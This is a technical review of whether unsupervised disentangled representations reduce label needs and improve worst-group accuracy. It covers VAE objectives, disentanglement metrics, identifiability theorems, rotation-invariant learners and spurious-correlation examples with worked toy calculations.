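# Can unsupervised disentangled representations improve sample efficiency and worst-group accuracy?

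## The hypothesis and how it is tested

Machine-learning systems usually classify an input by first using an encoder, typically a neural network, to turn it into a list of numbers called its *code*. Each number is a *coordinate*, and later steps work on the code instead of the raw data. Representation learning is the search for codes that make these later steps easy, and disentanglement is one proposal about what such codes should look like.

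In a toy set of images, each image contains a single object, a square or a circle, in red or blue. Shape and colour are the set's *factors of variation*, properties that differ between examples and help generate them. The pixels mix the two factors together, since changing either one alters hundreds of pixel values. In a *disentangled* code, one coordinate depends only on shape (say +1 for a square and −1 for a circle) and another only on colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). An entangled code can hold the same information, but changing only the colour moves several coordinates, including those that help identify the shape.

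The hypothesis is that an encoder can learn a disentangled representation without labels, that later tasks using this representation will need fewer labelled examples, and that classifiers built on it will be less affected by correlations that happen to hold in the training data.

### Where the claim comes from

The usual reference is a review, *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012; journal version 2013). Bengio and colleagues argued that an engineer who knows the task can build features that ignore everything else, such as colour when classifying shapes. But someone who builds a representation before the task is known can't tell what to ignore, and the same representation may have to serve several tasks that depend on different factors. Discarding colour would help with classifying shapes but make the representation useless for sorting by colour. They concluded that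 the most robust approach is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical, so that the irrelevant factors can be ignored later, for each task.

This advice assumes that factors in the world mostly change independently of one another, and that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly carries over to new values of the others. The review offers both assumptions as general-purpose priors, or reasonable starting beliefs.

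*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues most clearly that separating the factors should reduce the number of labels needed. In it, Bengio wrote that supervised learning could focus on the relevant parts of the code. Suppose a code has ten coordinates and one of them tracks shape. A learner that must tell squares from circles has to find that coordinate and a threshold on it, which is a far smaller search than one over functions of several thousand pixels.

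Bengio's definition in that paper is looser than one coordinate per factor. A simple transformation of the code, such as a linear one, should recover the factors, and ideally that transformation should depend on only a few elements of the code. Much of the later dispute is about whether any benefits come from the factors being easy to recover from the code as a whole or from each factor being confined to a few elements.

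*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known illustration of the robustness half of the hypothesis. It describes an imagined simulator that draws small green apples and, because shape, size and colour vary independently, can also draw small red ones and big green ones. If a representation keeps these factors separate, a classifier that relies on shape will do as well when size or colour changes. This is true, but the argument assumes that the classifier relies on shape and gives no reason why one trained on mostly green apples would. Higgins and colleagues also expected their method to significantly improve transfer and fast learning, which they stated as a belief for others to check.

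### The two-stage test

Researchers test the label-saving claim in two stages. They first train an encoder on unlabelled images. Then they freeze its weights and train a small predictor on its codes with a limited number of labels. Because the encoder is frozen, if two encoders are compared using the same kind of predictor and the same labelled images, any gap in accuracy comes from the codes.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used this design in a study of more than 12,000 trained models. Their *downstream task*, the labelled task that follows the encoder's training, was the simplest available, which is to recover the factors themselves from the code. They tried logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates, and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small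 decision trees that each test one coordinate at a time. The design is still used in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), which trains boosted trees on learned codes with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels.

### Learning a code without labels

Most of the encoders in these experiments are trained as part of variational autoencoders (VAEs), which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced. An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, a second network that is trained to rebuild the image from the code. Training needs no labels because the target is the image itself.

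In a VAE the encoder gives a range of plausible codes for each image. For every coordinate it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, training draws a code at random from the corresponding bell curve, and the decoder works from that draw. With x for the image and z for the code, training maximises

log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

averaged over the images and over the random draws. The term log p(x|z) rewards reconstruction: it is high when the decoder, given the code, assigns high probability to the original image. In the other term, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder outputs for this image, and p(z) is the *prior*, a distribution fixed in advance in which every coordinate is an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they move apart.

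For bell curves the penalty has a simple form. Each coordinate costs

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A coordinate that carries no information about the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and its KL penalty is zero. In the toy set, a coordinate that puts squares at μ = +1 and circles at μ = −1, with σ = 0.1 for both, has a penalty of about 2.3. Encoding shape this way improves the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that penalty.

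The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues changes one thing. It multiplies the penalty by a number β:

log p(x|z) − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the value used in the β-VAE paper for simple two-dimensional shapes, the penalty for the shape coordinate is about 9.2 instead of 2.3. The paper derives the formula from the constrained problem of reconstructing the data as well as possible while keeping the divergence from the prior under a fixed limit. β is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit. The paper's reasoning is that a tight limit forces the encoder towards the most efficient description of the data, and that if independent factors generated the data, a description with independent coordinates should be efficient.

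A year later Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, looked at what β actually multiplies. Averaged over the whole data set, the KL penalty splits exactly into two parts:

I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over all images. Penalising KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) pulls this distribution towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent, which favours disentangling. The other term, I(x; z), is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about the image. A large β also reduces this information, so reconstructions blur and the code may lose factors that change only a few pixels, even though the method is meant to discard as little as possible.

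Three successors aim the penalty more narrowly:

- FactorVAE, from the same paper by Kim and Mnih, leaves the ordinary VAE penalty alone and adds one on *total correlation*, the divergence between q(z) and the product of its single-coordinate distributions, which it estimates by training a second network to tell real codes from codes with their coordinates shuffled between images.
- β-TCVAE, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, penalises the same total correlation but estimates it directly from samples, without the second network.
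- DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, penalises the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and a prior with independent coordinates, in practice by pushing the covariances between coordinates towards zero.

All of these methods reward independence, which is not enough for disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that a code that carries no information has a total correlation of zero. Higgins and colleagues add that older techniques such as principal component analysis also produce independent or uncorrelated coordinates, which do not generally line up with the factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which factors a code should separate. Experiments are needed to tell whether the methods still find the right factors on real image sets.

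### Scoring disentanglement

After training, researchers usually take the encoder's mean μ as the code and measure how well its coordinates match the known factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sorts the scores for this into two kinds. The first measures how the code responds to an intervention on a factor. The second summarizes, in a single number, a table of how strongly each coordinate relates to each factor.

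The FactorVAE score belongs to the intervening family. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a factor, for example shape, and generate a batch of images in which it stays fixed while everything else varies at random.
2. Encode the images.
3. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the full data set, so that coordinates on different scales become comparable.
4. Note which coordinate varies least within the batch.
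5. Repeat for many batches, and let a majority vote decide which factor each coordinate stands for. The score is the share of batches in which this vote names the right factor.

In the disentangled toy code, fixing shape makes the shape coordinate constant while the colour coordinate still varies, so every vote is correct and the score is 100%. This method replaced an earlier one by Higgins and colleagues, which trained a linear classifier on differences between codes. Kim and Mnih showed that the older score could reach 100% even when the code was missing one factor, because the classifier could identify that factor by elimination.

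The Mutual Information Gap (MIG), introduced by Chen and colleagues, is a table-building metric. For each factor, it takes the difference between the two largest amounts of information that any single coordinate has about that factor, then divides by the total information in the factor. The score is the average over factors. It is 1 when, for every factor, one coordinate has all the information and the others have none, and it falls towards 0 as the top two coordinates become equally informative.

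Eastwood and Williams proposed the third common score, DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), in 2018. To compute it, one trains a model to predict every factor from the code and records how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. Disentanglement is high when each coordinate matters for only one factor, and completeness is high when each factor depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. All three measures are still used outside image research. For example, *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports them for codes that describe which task a simulated robot faces.

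All of these scores require the true factors. The FactorVAE score requires holding one factor fixed while resampling the rest, which in practice means having the program that made the images or a complete grid of its outputs. MIG and DCI require the value of every factor for a sizeable sample. The controlled experiments therefore use synthetic images. This requirement also creates a difficulty for the hypothesis. Someone who trains fifty encoders and keeps the one with the best score has used labels to choose it, and those labels should be counted when the method is promoted for settings where labels are scarce. For this reason, Locatello and colleagues argued that nobody should select models by their disentanglement score in an unsupervised study. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) acknowledges that it still assumes the target factors are known in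 advance, as most earlier approaches do, whereas in real data they may be unknown or much more complex.

### Disentanglement and informativeness

*Informativeness* is the accuracy with which a simple model, usually a linear one, can predict the factors from the whole code, however they are spread over its coordinates. It is the main rival explanation for any benefit that disentanglement appears to bring. A code can be perfectly informative without being disentangled at all. For example, rotating the disentangled toy code by 45 degrees entangles it but leaves it just as informative.

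| Image | Separated code (shape, colour) | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

In the rotated code, neither coordinate represents shape or colour alone. If the first coordinate is 0, the image could be a red square or a blue circle. When the four kinds of image are equally common, each coordinate carries half a bit of information about shape and half a bit about colour, so the gap between the most and second most informative coordinates is zero for each factor, and MIG drops from 1 to 0. The FactorVAE score drops to 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two factors, because fixing the shape now leaves both coordinates with the same variance.

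A linear model can read shape and colour as well after the rotation as before, even though they no longer align with the axes. The sum of the two rotated coordinates is 1.41 for both squares and −1.41 for both circles, and the sign of the second coordinate minus the first gives the colour.

Encoders that score well on disentanglement may also have kept more information about the factors, and a predictor would then do better on their codes whether or not the axes line up with the factors. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether some of the disentanglement scores in their own data also partly captured this informativeness. A convincing test of the hypothesis has to hold informativeness constant or correct for it.

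### Measuring the two benefits

*Sample efficiency* is how few labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. The direct way to measure it is to train the predictor on increasing numbers of labels and see when its accuracy reaches a chosen threshold. Locatello and colleagues used a shortcut, dividing the average accuracy with 100 labels by the average accuracy with 10,000. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* reports the same kind of ratio. On one image set, the predictor's accuracy with 100 labels was 89.0% of its accuracy with 10,000.

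The ratio is convenient, but it can mislead unless the accuracies are reported alongside it. A code that supports 60% accuracy with both 100 and 10,000 labels has a ratio of 1. A code that supports 80% accuracy with 100 labels and 100% with 10,000 has a ratio of only 0.8, even though it is more accurate with either number of labels.

Researchers use *worst-group accuracy* to measure the harm from a *spurious correlation*, a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. They divide the examples into *groups*, one for each combination of label and attribute, compute the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest.

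In a toy example with 1,000 images, the label is shape and colour is the misleading attribute. There are 475 red squares and 475 blue circles, but only 25 blue squares and 25 red circles. One classifier uses only colour, and labels red images as squares and blue images as circles. Another uses only shape and is right 92% of the time, whatever the colour.

| Group | Images | Reads colour alone | Reads shape, 92% reliable |
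|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Blue circles | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Blue squares | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| Red circles | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| **Average over images** | 1,000 | **95%** | **92%** |
| **Worst group** | | **0%** | **92%** |

The colour classifier has the higher average accuracy but misclassifies every blue square and every red circle. Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average error on the training set, so it would select the colour classifier of the two. That classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%, which is chance level, on images in which colour and shape were unrelated.

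The table also shows that more labels of the same kind would help only slowly, because only 50 of the 1,000 images contain evidence that colour is the wrong feature to use. Such small groups also make the measurement noisy, because one changed prediction in a group of 25 images moves that group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### The image sets

Four synthetic datasets recur in the controlled experiments. Each contains every combination of its factor values, so the factors are uncorrelated unless researchers remove some images.

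- **dSprites**: 737,280 small black-and-white images of a heart, an oval or a square, which Higgins and colleagues generated by varying shape, size, rotation and horizontal and vertical position.
- **Shapes3D**: computer-rendered scenes of one object in a room, with varying object shape, size and colour, wall colour, floor colour and viewing angle.
- **MPI3D**: images of a robot arm holding an object, in versions that range from simple renderings (MPI3D-toy) to photographs of the real apparatus.
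- **Cars3D**: rendered cars that differ in model and in the horizontal and vertical angle of view.

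## Theory: when separated factors should save labels

Rotating the toy code entangled it, but a linear model could still predict shape and colour from it without error. Likewise, a predictor can recover the factors from any reversible recoding if it is flexible enough to undo that recoding. This limits the possible sources of any benefit from disentanglement.

### Recoding and the best possible predictor

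Suppose an encoder turns an image into a code z, and an invertible function τ turns z into a new code τ(z). Any predictor on z has a counterpart on τ(z) that undoes τ, applies the original predictor, and so gives the same answer for every image. Any predictor on τ(z) likewise has a counterpart on z, so the best possible accuracy is the same for both codes.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) prove a version of this as part of a theory of when later tasks can reuse a representation. They also checked it by recoding a frozen representation in several reversible ways and fitting new predictors to each version. The predictors scored 0.4096 on new tasks with the original code and 0.4099 when all images shared one recoding. When each image had its own recoding, the score fell to 0.0154, because no single predictor could work for all the codes. Rotating a whole code is a shared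 recoding, so it does not cause this kind of failure.

The argument holds only if the predictor can undo τ. A linear predictor can undo a rotation or any other invertible linear map, but not a nonlinear recoding, which may reduce its accuracy.

With ordinary linear prediction, a separated code does not reach the shared optimum with fewer labels than a mixed one. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) compares a disentangled code f(x) with a mixed code L f(x), where L is an invertible matrix. Weights W on the disentangled code give the scores W f(x), and weights W L⁻¹ on the mixed code give the same scores, so both codes allow the same set of prediction rules. If one rule in that set has the highest likelihood on the training labels, a learner that maximizes likelihood will pick it with either code and make identical predictions on new images.

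So separating the factors can help only when the learner has too few labels to reach the optimum and has a bias that depends on the axes of the code.

### Counting labels when one coordinate matters

The most favourable case is a label that depends on a single coordinate. Suppose the code has d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 or −1 equally often. One coordinate matches the label on 90% of images, and each of the others matches it on 50%. The learner knows that one coordinate is enough, but not which one. It can count how often each coordinate matches the label on n labelled images and keep the one that matches most often.

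This works whenever every observed share lies within 0.2 of its true value, because the useful coordinate then scores above 0.7 and all the others score below it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes is likely to stray from its expected value. For a deviation of 0.2 or more, the probability is at most 2 exp(−2n · 0.2²), or 2 exp(−0.08n). The chance that at least one of the d shares strays this far is at most the sum of the individual chances, a step known as the union bound. Requiring 2d exp(−0.08n) ≤ 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives

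n ≥ ln(40d) / 0.08

| Coordinates in the code | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 75 |
| 100 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 133 |
| 1,000,000 | 219 |

Multiplying the number of coordinates by ten adds only about 29 labels. These label counts are upper bounds on the number needed, so the method will often succeed with fewer. The bounds also hold when the useless coordinates are correlated with one another, since the union bound does not require independence.

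Now suppose the original coordinates are independent, and a rotation spreads the useful one evenly over all d new coordinates. The useful coordinate had a correlation of 0.8 with the label, but each new one has a correlation of 0.8/√d. With d = 100 that is 0.08, and the sign of any one coordinate matches the label about 53% of the time, so picking the best coordinate is barely better than guessing. A weighted sum of all 100 can still reach 90% accuracy, but the learner must estimate 100 weights, and chance patterns in the labels add error to each. The number of labels needed then tends to grow in proportion to d rather than log d.

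### Rotation-invariant learners

Many standard learners need the larger number of labels even when the code separates the factors perfectly. A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs in the same way never changes its predictions (Ng, 2004, *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*). Such a learner is equally accurate on a disentangled code and on any rotation of it, however many labels it has.

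The penalty a learner uses can make it depend on the axes. L2 and L1 regularisation are two common penalties that discourage large weights, to keep the learner from fitting noise. L2 penalises the sum of the squared weights, and L1 penalises the sum of their absolute values. Suppose the right rule on a separated code of 100 coordinates puts a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the rest. Both sums are 1. After the even rotation, the same rule needs 100 weights of size 0.1, so the L2 sum is still 1 but the L1 sum is 10. L1 regularisation therefore favours the separated code, where the rule uses fewer coordinates, while L2 regularisation favours neither code.

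Ng proved a result for each kind of learner:

- **L1-regularised logistic regression.** If some rule that uses only r of the d coordinates predicts well, the learner gets close to its performance with a number of labels that grows with log d, and polynomially with r, the size of the weights and the required precision.
- **Any rotation-invariant learner.** For every such learner there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds a threshold, and yet the learner needs a number of labels of order d/ε to bring its error rate down to ε.

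The lower bound follows from a rotation argument. Learning an arbitrary linear boundary in d dimensions is known to require on the order of d/ε labels in the worst case. Such a hard problem can be rotated so that the boundary depends only on the first coordinate. A rotation-invariant learner performs exactly as it did before the rotation, so it still needs on the order of d/ε labels.

Ng also compared the two penalties on simulated data with 100 training examples and one relevant feature. As the number of features rose to 1,000, the error with the L1 penalty stayed very low, while the error with the L2 penalty quickly approached 50%, or chance level. The L1 penalty also did better when three features were relevant, and when each feature was half as relevant as the one before.

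Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners includes logistic regression with an L2 penalty or none, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks whose initial weights are drawn from a rotationally symmetric distribution. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives further lower bounds for such networks when their input layer is fully connected. Decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time are not rotation-invariant. In the two-stage test, boosted trees can therefore benefit from aligned axes, but L2-regularised logistic regression cannot. If it does better on one code than on another, the codes must differ by more than a rotation.

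Ng's lower bound is a worst case, and the simulations had at most 200 examples. Later work found that the disadvantage persists when labels outnumber coordinates. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) established this for linear problems with added noise. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, extended it to classification. In their setting the inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates, only s of which affect the probability of a positive label. They measured excess risk, the amount by which a learner's average logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible value:

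- Every rotation-invariant learner has an excess risk of order at least (d − 1)/n.
- A simple learner that is not rotation-invariant has an excess risk of order at most s log(d)/n. It uses gradient descent but writes each weight as a product of two numbers, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ.

Ignoring the unknown constants, d = 1,000 and s = 1 give 999/n compared with about 7/n. The gap arises because a rotation-invariant learner does equally well whichever direction in the code determines the label, so it cannot beat the best predictor for a world in which every direction is equally likely.

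The gap comes from the randomness of the labels. If the learner received the true probability for each example, instead of the yes or no that an ordinary class label gives, slightly more than d examples would be enough to recover the weights exactly on any rotation of the code.

### Sparse tasks and disentangled codes

Lachapelle and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learned representations. They assume that the label depends on only ℓ of m factors, so the true weight matrix W has ℓ non-zero columns. They restrict the learner to at most ℓ coordinates.

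This restriction reduces overfitting on any code because it leaves fewer rules to choose from, but on some codes it also excludes the right rule. With unlimited data, the ideal weights on the code L f(x) are W L⁻¹. If the code is disentangled, L only reorders and rescales the coordinates, so W L⁻¹ still has ℓ non-zero columns and the learner can find it. If L mixes the coordinates, W L⁻¹ can have more than ℓ non-zero columns, up to m, and in that case no rule that uses only ℓ coordinates will match it.

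They illustrated this with a simulation that had 100 correlated factors, of which five affected the outcome. One code consisted of the true factors and the other was a random rotation of them. They fitted linear regressions with an L1 penalty (the lasso) and an L2 penalty (ridge regression), using between 25 and 150 examples:

- With 25 examples, the lasso on the disentangled code explained more than half of the variance in the outcome. The other three combinations explained almost none.
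- The lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the disentangled code and with 150 on the rotated one.
- Ridge regression performed the same on both codes.
- The advantage of the disentangled code shrank as more factors affected the outcome, up to 80 of the 100.

This is a threefold saving in labels. Both codes contain the same information, so a difference in informativeness can't explain it. But the disentangled code was the true factors, so the simulation shows only how many labels a perfect encoder would save on a sparse linear task. It doesn't show whether such an encoder can be trained.

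### Learning the code from many sparse tasks

Sparse predictors benefit from a disentangled code. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, requiring the predictors for many tasks to be sparse also forces the code they share to be disentangled.

Each task has its own true weights W, and all tasks depend on the same underlying factors f(x). Training looks for the encoder f̂ that minimises the average over tasks and examples of

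−log p(y; Ŵ f̂(x))

where Ŵ, for each task, is the best-fitting weight matrix that satisfies

‖Ŵ‖₂,₀ ≤ ‖W‖₂,₀

The symbol ‖·‖₂,₀ counts the non-zero columns of a matrix, which is the number of coordinates the predictor uses. So the encoder has to support a perfect fit on every task while each predictor uses no more coordinates than there are relevant factors. The theorem states that any continuous encoder that achieves the minimum satisfies

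f̂(x) = D P f(x)

where P reorders the coordinates and D rescales them. That is Lachapelle and colleagues' definition of a disentangled code.

Some of the assumptions are fairly mild. The distribution of labels must determine the scores that produced it, and both the factors and the tasks must vary enough that no direction in the code goes unused. These conditions already determine the code up to an invertible matrix L. Two stronger assumptions then rule out mixing:

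- **Tasks must use different combinations of factors.** For every factor, the tasks that ignore it must together use all the others. In the toy set this requires one task that depends on shape alone and another that depends on colour alone. If every task used both, a code that mixed them would be just as good.
- **Weights must vary freely among tasks that use the same factors.** Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample with three factors and only three weight vectors, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each task uses two factors, and there is a matrix that mixes all three factors and still lets every task get by with two coordinates.

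Unlike most results of this kind, the theorem does not require the factors to be independent. To test it, Lachapelle and colleagues built artificial tasks from Shapes3D, each with 50 labelled images and an outcome that depended on a random subset of the six factors. Exact column counts are impractical to optimise, so they used an L1 penalty instead. They matched each code's coordinates to the true factors one to one, then scored the code by the average correlation between them. When the factors were uncorrelated, the L1 method scored 0.99, against 0.63 without a penalty. When the factors had a correlation of 0.9, it scored 0.96, against 0.79 with an L2 penalty. When every task used all six factors, the L1 method did poorly, and worse than the L2 version.

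This route to disentanglement requires many labels, whereas the original hypothesis was that a disentangled code could be learned without any. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, and the experiment generated new ones throughout training. A later task could still be learned from few labels, but the total saving depends on already having many labelled tasks that use the same factors.

Lachapelle and colleagues also tried sparse predictors on miniImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for few-shot learning. Each task was to learn five new classes from five labelled images per class, using a code with about 16,000 coordinates. Dropping roughly 30% of the coordinates from the predictors left accuracy unchanged, and dropping more lowered it, so the sparse predictors at best matched the ordinary ones. The true factors of these photographs are unknown, so the experiment also cannot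 show whether the code was disentangled.

### Which later tasks benefit

These savings depend on the later tasks. Meng and colleagues define the *task-relevant state* for a family of tasks as the coarsest description of an input that still determines the right answer to every task in the family. If the only task is to sort the toy images by shape, "square or circle" is enough. If there is also a task about colour, the description must distinguish all four combinations of shape and colour. An encoder that loses any of these distinctions makes at least one task impossible to solve exactly, which supports Bengio and colleagues' advice to discard as little as is practical.

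Their experiments also show that the number of labels matters. They trained some encoders on a source task alone and others on the same task plus a second objective, to make a chosen description of the input recoverable from the code. On new tasks that depended on this description, the second objective raised the average score by 0.17 when predictors had 1 to 16 labelled examples per state. With all the labels, the gain was 0.02, and its confidence interval included zero.

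But on another family of tasks built from Shapes3D, the second objective lowered the score by 0.037 with few labels and by 0.003 with all of them, even though every encoder had perfect accuracy on the source task.

These results fit the expectation that differences between codes matter most when labels are scarce. They are weaker evidence for disentanglement itself, because the encoders learned the description from labels and nothing in the training objective gave each property its own coordinate. The gain could come from the codes being more informative.

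### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The label savings above assume that someone already has a disentangled code. Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can be sure of finding one from unlabelled data alone. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) with a joint probability density. For any such factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions f with both of these properties:

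- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere, so every coordinate of f(z) changes when any single factor changes.

The simplest example uses two independent factors that each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They could be the horizontal position z₁ and the vertical position z₂ of an object. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

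It depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points looks the same from every angle. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies that they are independent. So u₁ and u₂ also follow two independent bell curves, but they measure position along the diagonals, so moving the object sideways changes both.

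One could describe the images as the product of horizontal and vertical position or of the two diagonal positions. Both descriptions generate the same images with the same frequencies. A method that receives only the images has to return the same code whichever description is the true one, so it must be wrong in at least one case, and more images will not help. Penalties on dependence between coordinates do not help either, because the total correlation is zero for both.

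A plain rotation would give the game away for many other distributions. Two independent uniform factors fill a square, for example, and rotating them by 45 degrees produces a diamond. The general proof gets around this in three steps:

1. Stretch each factor separately until it follows a bell curve.
2. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries.
3. Reverse the stretching, so that each coordinate has its original distribution again.

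The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating data. A method could still succeed on data with a particular structure if it has a matching *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues make this point, and they study 12,000 models to test whether the biases of existing VAEs are good enough.

They also suggest weak supervision, which uses training signals less informative than labels, such as images grouped by a shared property or consecutive frames of a video. Two toy images that differ only in colour differ in one coordinate of the separated code but in both coordinates of the rotated one. Training on pairs known to differ in only one factor can therefore rule out the rotated code, even if that factor isn't identified.

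### Assumptions that make the factors identifiable

A representation is *identifiable* if ideal data would determine it up to harmless changes, such as the order and sign of its coordinates. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, proved that an autoencoder can come close to this without any labels, under three main conditions:

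- The factors are independent and do not follow bell curves.
- The process that turns factors into images nearly preserves distances, so that similar changes in the factors produce similar amounts of change in the image.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the images perfectly, and its decoder also nearly preserves distances.

The autoencoder then recovers the factors up to a rotation, a reflection or a shift, with small error. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, removes the rotation by searching for coordinates that are independent and not bell-shaped. The conditions exclude the ambiguities in the impossibility proof. The first condition rules out the rotated Gaussian. For other distributions, a function that thoroughly mixes the factors without changing their distribution has to distort distances.

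It is unclear how often real data meet these conditions. Nelson and colleagues show that sliding a white square across a black background preserves distances up to a constant factor, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. They acknowledge that such image sets are overly simple.

Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the codes of ordinary autoencoders on four sets of synthetic or robot images and measured how far each coordinate encoded a single factor. The average score was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder without ICA. On MPI3D, β-TCVAE scored 0.51 and the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.44. Training used no labels, but they used the known factors to select the models, so these scores are a best case.

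They then applied a large pretrained model of cell images to a practical problem, detecting whether an experimenter had disabled a particular gene. They transformed the model's codes so that the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, then rotated them either with ICA or at random. They trained boosted trees on the rotated codes and tested them on images from laboratory plates not used in training.

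The ICA rotation did better than the random one for all six genes. The measure was the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen altered sample higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. ICA raised this probability by 0.023 to 0.043, for example from 0.678 to 0.709 for CYP11B1. The trees also relied on fewer coordinates with ICA.

Because the two codes are rotations of each other, the gain must come from the choice of axes. The gain is smaller, between 0.004 and 0.025, when measured against the rescaled code before any further rotation. The experiment used about 22,000 unaltered samples as controls. It shows a modest gain in accuracy on new plates, but it did not vary the number of labels, so it does not measure how many labels the better axes would save.

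## Theory: why separation alone does not protect the worst group

A learner that selects the single most predictive coordinate needs few labels, but it may select the wrong factor. If colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, a separated code makes colour as easy to select as shape.

### A separated code with a failing group

Suppose an encoder has separated shape from colour in the toy images. Coordinate 1 gives the correct shape for 90% of images of each colour, and coordinate 2 always gives the correct colour. As in the earlier example with 1,000 images, the label is the shape, and colour agrees with it 95% of the time.

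Now take an image for which coordinate 1 indicates a square and coordinate 2 indicates blue. This can happen in two ways:

- The image shows a square, coordinate 1 is right and the colour is unusual. For a square, the probability is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.
- The image shows a circle, coordinate 1 is wrong and the colour is the usual one. For a circle, the probability is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

Because squares and circles are equally common, Bayes' rule gives odds of 0.045 to 0.095 for a square against a circle. The image is therefore a circle with probability 0.095/0.14, or 68%, so the best guess follows colour. The best guess also follows colour when coordinate 1 indicates a circle but the image is red. When the coordinates agree, colour and shape give the same guess.

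The most accurate predictor on the training distribution is therefore the earlier colour classifier, with 95% accuracy on average and 0% on blue squares and red circles. A classifier using only coordinate 1 would have 90% accuracy in every group. More labels of the same kind can't close this gap, because the calculation already uses the true probabilities.

Logistic regression leads to the same rule. If +1 stands for square and for red, the log-odds of a square are

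2.20 z₁ + 2.94 z₂

where 2.20 is ln(0.9/0.1) and 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). Colour has the larger weight and decides every disagreement. An L1 penalty, which lets a learner benefit from separated axes, would make things no better: as it grows, it removes shape before colour. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports a related result for linear models with many inputs, in which the regularisation that minimises test loss still leaves some reliance on the spurious feature.

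Even with a perfect reading of shape, training might not find the best predictor, which would use shape. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network whose inputs are all +1 or −1, with each factor in its own input. The label depends on whether the first two inputs are equal, and the third input usually agrees with the label. The true rule is right in every group but has to combine two inputs, while the shortcut needs only the third. They proved that, if the minority groups are rare enough, standard training drives accuracy towards 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough examples to learn the true rule if the third input were absent. They also have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too when the minority share stays fixed.

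### What separation makes easier to repair

Someone who knows that colour is misleading can delete coordinate 2 and get 90% accuracy in every group. In the rotated code, deleting either coordinate also removes information about shape. Separation also makes the colour coordinate easier to find by eye, because a person can change one coordinate, decode the result and see that only the colour has changed.

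A balanced sample removes the need to identify colour. If all four groups are equally common, colour agrees with the label half the time, so its weight in the logistic regression falls from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the weight on shape stays at 2.20. Finding the shape coordinate among ten is then the selection problem from the previous section, and 75 labels are enough to solve it.

Collecting a balanced sample of 76 images would require sorting about 760 images by both shape and colour. The sample needs 19 images from each minority group, and each of these groups makes up 2.5% of the training distribution.

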